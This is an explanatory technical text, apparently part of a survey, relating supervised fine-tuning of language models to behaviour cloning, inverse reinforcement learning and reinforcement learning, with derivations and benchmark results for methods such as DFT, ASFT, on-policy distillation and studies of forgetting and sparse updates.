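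Collecting the missing transitions can take a lot of interaction with the environment. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning with interaction has the same exploration problem as reinforcement learning. A branching environment with two choices at each of 20 steps has over a million paths, and in the worst case the learner must try them all to find the one with a reward. Efficient methods instead start the learner's practice episodes from states the demonstrator visited. This focuses exploration on useful parts of the environment but requires a simulator, or some other way to put the learner in those states.

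## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models

A language model also works in a branching environment. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is chosen from tens of thousands of options.

### Text generation as a decision process

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic and known. The policy π(a|s) is the model's probability for the next token. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of recorded responses, so it is behaviour cloning and uses the same loss.

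This structure removes some of the earlier difficulties. Each state and action has only one next state, so a squared Bellman error has no variance term. The choice of prompt is the only randomness outside the policy. One can also start the model from any state simply by supplying the text.

But the model can't delete a token, so it can never return to a demonstrated state after a mistake. It can write that its last step was wrong, but this leads to another new state. In the two-state loop, information about transitions helped because it taught the learner to go back from X to D. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the model's inability to go back is why training on its own samples improved performance so little in their experiments. An earlier method, SequenceMatch, gave the model a token that deletes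 the previous one.

### Fine-tuning as IQ-Learn without a penalty

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, work out what IQ-Learn becomes in this setting. With γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward, the objective for a recorded response of H tokens is

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in each term gives

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] + Σₜ [ V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

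The middle sum telescopes to V(s₀) − V(s_H). The two copies of V(s₀) cancel, and V(s_H) is zero because nothing follows the end of the response. Since Q − V is the log-probability of the token, what remains is

Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Maximising the IQ-Learn objective is therefore the same as minimising the fine-tuning loss. This is the general equivalence between behavioural cloning and min-max inverse reinforcement learning, applied to text.

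Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward for every token as well as a policy. Any policy with full support defines such rewards, so this doesn't show that the rewards are useful. They also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the occupancy divided by μ, the strength of the reward penalty. The theorem requires μ to be positive, but ordinary fine-tuning has no reward penalty. The proof also assumes that the best policy matches the demonstrator exactly. As we saw earlier, this is possible with a squared penalty only if the demonstrator acts uniformly at random.

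### What a non-zero penalty changes

Wulfmeier and colleagues had already tested the penalised version. For each recorded token, their loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ [ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) ]²

The bracket is the implied reward, so this is regularised cloning on the demonstrations. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

If each prompt has only one recorded response, the penalty need not change the best policy. For any token probabilities, we can work backwards from the end of the response and set V(s) to γV(s′) − log π(a|s), which makes every implied reward zero. But we can't freely set the level of a neural network's logits in each state, so the penalty can still affect how the network generalises.

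When the data contain several responses to the same prompt, the penalty can directly change the best policy. It can make the model's answers vary more than the recorded ones, just as a squared penalty made the driver at the junction brake 78% of the time instead of 90%.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school maths problems. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on summaries, maths and translation. The penalty brought small gains in task performance and larger gains in the diversity of responses. On the smallest set of news summaries, plain fine-tuning overfitted and got steadily worse, but the penalised version did not. An entropy bonus did not provide the same protection, and it reduced task performance.

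These results came from training on recorded responses alone. One update of the largest T5 model took 1,355 milliseconds instead of 1,031. Adding the model's own samples increased diversity further, but generating them took longer than the update.

The researchers also tested whether the implied rewards reflect quality, by comparing the total implied reward of each response with standard measures for a version trained partly on its own samples. The rank correlation was 0.64 with a word-overlap score for summaries, 0.43 with a translation score and 0.17 with correct answers in maths. On translation, the correlation rose with λ. At λ = 0, every correlation was between −0.05 and 0.04. The free constants may explain part of the difference between these results and the higher correlations, because without a penalty the level of V in each state is arbitrary.

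### Log-probability differences as token rewards

Li and colleagues obtained a useful reward from ordinary fine-tuning in another way. They saved a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and gave each token the reward

log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. The fine-tuned model was then trained with REINFORCE, which changes the probability of each sampled token in proportion to the total reward from that point on.

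If the reward were log π_final alone, further training with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would change nothing. Without the bonus, the model could earn more reward by ending its responses early, because every token has a negative reward. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability largely removes this preference for short responses.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and fine-tuning raised the probability of the better one from 0.4 at the halfway point to 0.5 at the end. If we use the difference as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the final model, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of 0.6. The reward therefore continues the change from the second half of fine-tuning, which helps only if that change was an improvement.

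The experiments used 100,000 prompts and responses from the Open-Orca data set for both stages. GPT-4o compared each new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new model won, counting ties as half a win. The numbers in brackets are the results when log π_final was the only reward.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
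| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 (49.8) | 62.5 (46.4) | 62.7 (46.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 (46.6) | 55.2 (44.9) | 59.8 (45.7) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 (44.5) | 60.7 (40.3) | 59.3 (42.7) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 (50.6) | 58.9 (48.1) | 66.8 (48.8) |

The difference reward beat plain fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, while log π_final alone beat it in only one, by a small margin. On these three tests, the method also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that use only demonstrations.

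Li and colleagues also tried keeping the soft values in the reward. At γ = 1 this adds only a term that depends on the current state, so in theory it doesn't change the expected update. In practice it lowered the win rates by about 2 to 9 points, probably because the network's estimates of those values are noisy. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response did worse than rewarding each token, most clearly on Mistral, where the win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.6%.

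### Fine-tuning as a weighted policy gradient

Fine-tuning can also be rewritten as reinforcement learning without using value functions. A policy-gradient method samples a response y from the model and follows, on average, the direction

E_π[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

For a recorded response y\*, fine-tuning follows ∇ log π(y\*). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this as an average over the model's own responses:

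∇ log π(y\*) = E_π[ 1{y = y\*} / π(y) × ∇ log π(y) ]

The indicator 1{y = y\*} is 1 if the model reproduces the recorded response and 0 otherwise. The model reproduces it with probability π(y\*), and dividing by π(y\*) cancels that probability. Fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration, weighted by one over the demonstration's probability. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use the same identity. The "sparse reward" in this derivation is just a way of writing the loss and doesn't assume that the demonstrator cares about only a few things.

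The weight in supervised fine-tuning makes unlikely demonstrations count for more than they would in reinforcement learning. If the model gives one demonstration a probability of 0.5 and another 0.005, an unweighted policy gradient multiplies the gradients of their log-probabilities by 0.5 and 0.005, while fine-tuning multiplies both by 1.

If the model gives the recorded token probability p, a fine-tuning step raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. Without the 1/p weight, the increase would be proportional to p(1 − p).

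| Probability of the recorded token | Push in fine-tuning | Push without the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Fine-tuning therefore makes its largest changes where the model gives the recorded tokens the lowest probability. Wu and colleagues blame the weight 1/π(y) for unstable training, and Gan and colleagues call the result "gradient explosion". This seems overstated because, although the weight has no upper limit, ordinary fine-tuning neither samples from the model nor multiplies by this weight. As the table shows, the gradient on the recorded token's logit can't exceed 1.

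### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues remove the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient:

−Σₜ [ pₜ, held constant ] × log pₜ

Since p∇log p equals ∇p, DFT maximises the sum of the recorded tokens' probabilities. This sum is the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it predicted each one from the recorded text before it. Because the objective is linear in the probabilities, its optimum puts all the probability on the most common choice. If the records contain A 90% of the time and B 10%, cloning learns those proportions, whereas DFT learns to answer A every time.

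Wu and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning raised most token probabilities, especially the lowest, while DFT pushed probabilities towards the extremes. The tokens with the lowest probabilities under DFT were often punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which have many acceptable alternatives.

They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

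| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

DFT also did better on programming tasks. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A fact the model doesn't know starts with a low probability, so DFT gives it almost no weight.

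There is reason to doubt that the importance-sampling argument explains the gains in maths. The derivation concerns whole responses, but weighting each whole response by its probability left the 1.5B model at 15.75, slightly below its score before training. Only the token-level version improved the score. The weights for whole responses are tiny, about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for a response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each.

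The evaluation may also have favoured DFT. The models generated answers at a sampling temperature of 1, where a model with sharper probabilities makes fewer random errors. A comparison at low temperature would show how much of the gain remains.

The size of DFT's advantage also depends on the baseline. For the 1.5B model, Wu and colleagues report 43.76 for fine-tuning and 64.89 for DFT on a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, a gap of about 21 points. Gan and colleagues reran both methods and report 60.66 and 64.35 on MATH, a gap of less than 4 points. They were testing their own rival method, so they had no reason to favour plain fine-tuning over DFT.

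### Why Anchored Fine-Tuning adds a KL term

Under DFT, a token that already has high probability under the model gets more weight, which raises its probability further. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe how this feedback loop concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data and the model drifts away from its starting point. They prove that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than standard supervised fine-tuning does. But the bound loosens as the model drifts, and DFT has no term that keeps the model close to a reference.

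Their method, ASFT, adds such a term to the DFT loss:

λ KL(π_base ‖ π), with λ = 0.05

Minimising KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model) is equivalent to behavioural cloning with the original model as the demonstrator, so it counteracts the tendency of dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) to drop alternatives.

The next table gives average accuracy on medical questions for LLaMA-2-7B and on maths for Qwen2.5-7B.

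| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
| Fine-tuning with KL | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

The KL term helped only when combined with DFT's weights. When added to plain fine-tuning, it removed most of the model's improvement on medical questions. With 10,000 medical examples, DFT alone made the model worse than it was before training, while ASFT, which combines DFT's weights with the KL term, improved it by more than 10 points.

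Gan and colleagues' tests are less favourable to ASFT. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ASFT beat DFT on five of six maths benchmarks, but it lost on five of six with the 1.5B version and on all six with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. The anchor may need a different strength for each model.

### Changes to the data instead of the loss

DFT and ASFT are both based on the view that the fine-tuning loss makes models generalise poorly. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the data is often the cause. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and General Points, a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

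Earlier work had found that fine-tuned models fail when the instructions change, for example when the Sokoban moves are called 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of up, down, left and right. Lin and colleagues reproduced this failure, and accuracy usually fell to near zero. They then gave models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. The success rate was almost as high as on the original task, except for one model on the card game. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

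The instructions are part of the state, so if they never vary during training, the cloning loss does not determine what the model should do under different ones. When Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves and the values of the cards, the models followed instructions they had not seen before. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped, but less, and it sometimes reduced performance on the original task.

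Varied instructions were not enough for harder puzzles. Models trained only on final answers did much worse on larger grids or with a fifth card. Training on worked reasoning improved performance considerably. With varied instructions and worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on these tasks.

However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. The study is also limited to two games with clear rules.

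### The direction of KL in on-policy distillation

A demonstrator that is itself a language model can do more than write responses. It can give the probability of every token in any text, including text that the learner wrote. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, set out how it differs from fine-tuning, writing π\* for the teacher and π for the student:

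- fine-tuning minimises KL(π\* ‖ π) on responses the teacher wrote
- on-policy distillation minimises KL(π ‖ π\*) on responses the student wrote

Fine-tuning gives every recorded token a credit of 1, whereas on-policy distillation gives each of the student's tokens a credit of log π\*(a|s) − log π(a|s), where π\* is the teacher and π is the student. If the student writes a wrong step to which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.003, the credit is −4.6, and the update makes that step less likely. Fine-tuning would lower the step's probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of the tokens in the teacher's text.

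Minimising KL(π ‖ π\*) between a student π and a teacher π\* is soft reinforcement learning with log π\* as the reward. A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would therefore reach the same policy through this objective as through supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by method A or method B with equal probability, and mixes them up once in a thousand times. A small student can either try both methods and often mix them up, or always use A.

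| Student | A | B | Confused | KL(π\* ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π\*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Commits to A | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |

The student that covers both methods scores better under fine-tuning, even though its output is confused a fifth of the time, while the student that rarely writes anything the teacher wouldn't scores better under on-policy distillation.

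Training on the student's own text addresses compounding errors, much as DAgger does, but the teacher can be unreliable when continuing from a student's mistake. Han and colleagues' update also credits each token only for its own log-ratio, so it leaves out the token's effect on later tokens.

Their experiments compare distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one against the group's average. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses fail. With a Qwen3 student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 47.67 for distillation, 51.57 for GRPO and 51.37 for the two losses added together. Average accuracy rose to 55.39 when they used distillation only on prompts where every response failed and added a few refinements, including fine-tuning on the teacher's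 correct solutions.

Han and colleagues conclude that simply adding the losses is ineffective. Their results support this for maths, where training on the summed loss did worse than GRPO with two of the three students and only slightly better with the third. But on programming tasks, it beat GRPO with all three, by 4.5 to 9.6 points.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can erase skills the model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on maths, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and on a robot task. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Across dozens of models trained with different settings, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests than supervised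 fine-tuned models that did equally well on the new task.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_base ‖ π), measured on the new task. In a small image experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. With the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to the source of the training data. In the image experiment, the model had to name any even digit when shown an even digit. Suppose it is shown a 4 and its initial probabilities are 0.6 for 4, 0.1 for 2 and 0.3 for 9. Reinforcement learning with a 0–1 reward moves it towards its initial distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, which gives 0.86 for 4 and 0.14 for 2. Among all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL(π ‖ π_base), at 0.36. If the fine-tuning labels are always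 2, the model must move to a policy with a KL of 2.30, although both policies are always right.

The paper proves that, under some conditions, policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest to the base policy. The theorem measures distance as KL(π ‖ π_base), but the best predictor of forgetting is the reverse divergence, KL(π_base ‖ π), which is infinite if the new policy never makes a mistake that the base policy sometimes made. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but doesn't explain the measured relationship between divergence and forgetting.

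Other experiments tested the explanation more directly. A method that learned only from the model's own correct responses caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so learning from failures does not explain GRPO's advantage. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's results. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns rather than on the training algorithm, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' emphasis on data. How well this conclusion holds for the largest models is unknown.

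### Changes to a few tokens

Reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may change only a few of the model's token choices. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model called SimpleRL and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed noticeably more positions.

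The original model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions. Any training that preserves ordinary grammar and arithmetic would leave many of these unchanged, so the comparison with fine-tuning is more informative than the percentages alone.

The team then tested whether the few changed positions affect accuracy. They generated responses with the original model but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also ran the test with the models' roles swapped. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition.

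| Main writer | Tokens from the other model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3.9% from SimpleRL | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | 5% from the original | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Original model | 7.8% from DAPO | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | 10.1% from the original | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The original model already ranked most of these tokens highly. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's first choice was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and 90% with SimpleRL.

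### Changes to the parameters

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's parameters across seven algorithms and ten models. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and training only the affected parameters produced almost the same model. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 36–92% for reinforcement learning.

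Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many training systems store weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that the gradients are dense, but that changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight are lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning and 0.00005 for most of their fine-tuning. With common optimisers, a single step is about as large as the learning rate, so the reinforcement learning step is far below the threshold and the fine-tuning step is close to it. Part of the difference between the two methods may therefore reflect their learning rates.

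Two measurements support this explanation. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined single updates of a 30-billion-parameter model. About 99% of the weights looked unchanged in bfloat16, but in one run only 0.54% were unchanged in float32.

### Measured and imposed sparsity

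Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse parameter changes without a penalty encouraging sparsity. Rounding removes small changes, as an absolute-value penalty would, but its threshold depends on the number format and the size of the weight. Zero changes produced by rounding are not evidence for a sparsity prior on rewards or policies.

Sparse token changes are more likely to result from the task than from the KL penalty, which doesn't itself favour sparsity. At the KL-regularised optimum, the policy matches the reference policy wherever all plausible tokens have equal Q-values. If only a few choices affect whether the final answer is right, a learner with a KL penalty will change only those choices. DAPO has no KL penalty, but its updates also depend on reward differences between responses.

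Sparse token changes don't imply sparse rewards, because a dense reward could produce equally few changes if the original model already did well on most of it. In these maths tasks, the training reward was already sparse because it depended on the final answer. Testing RCAL's prior on text would require penalising the absolute size of the implied rewards and comparing the result with Wulfmeier and colleagues' squared penalty.
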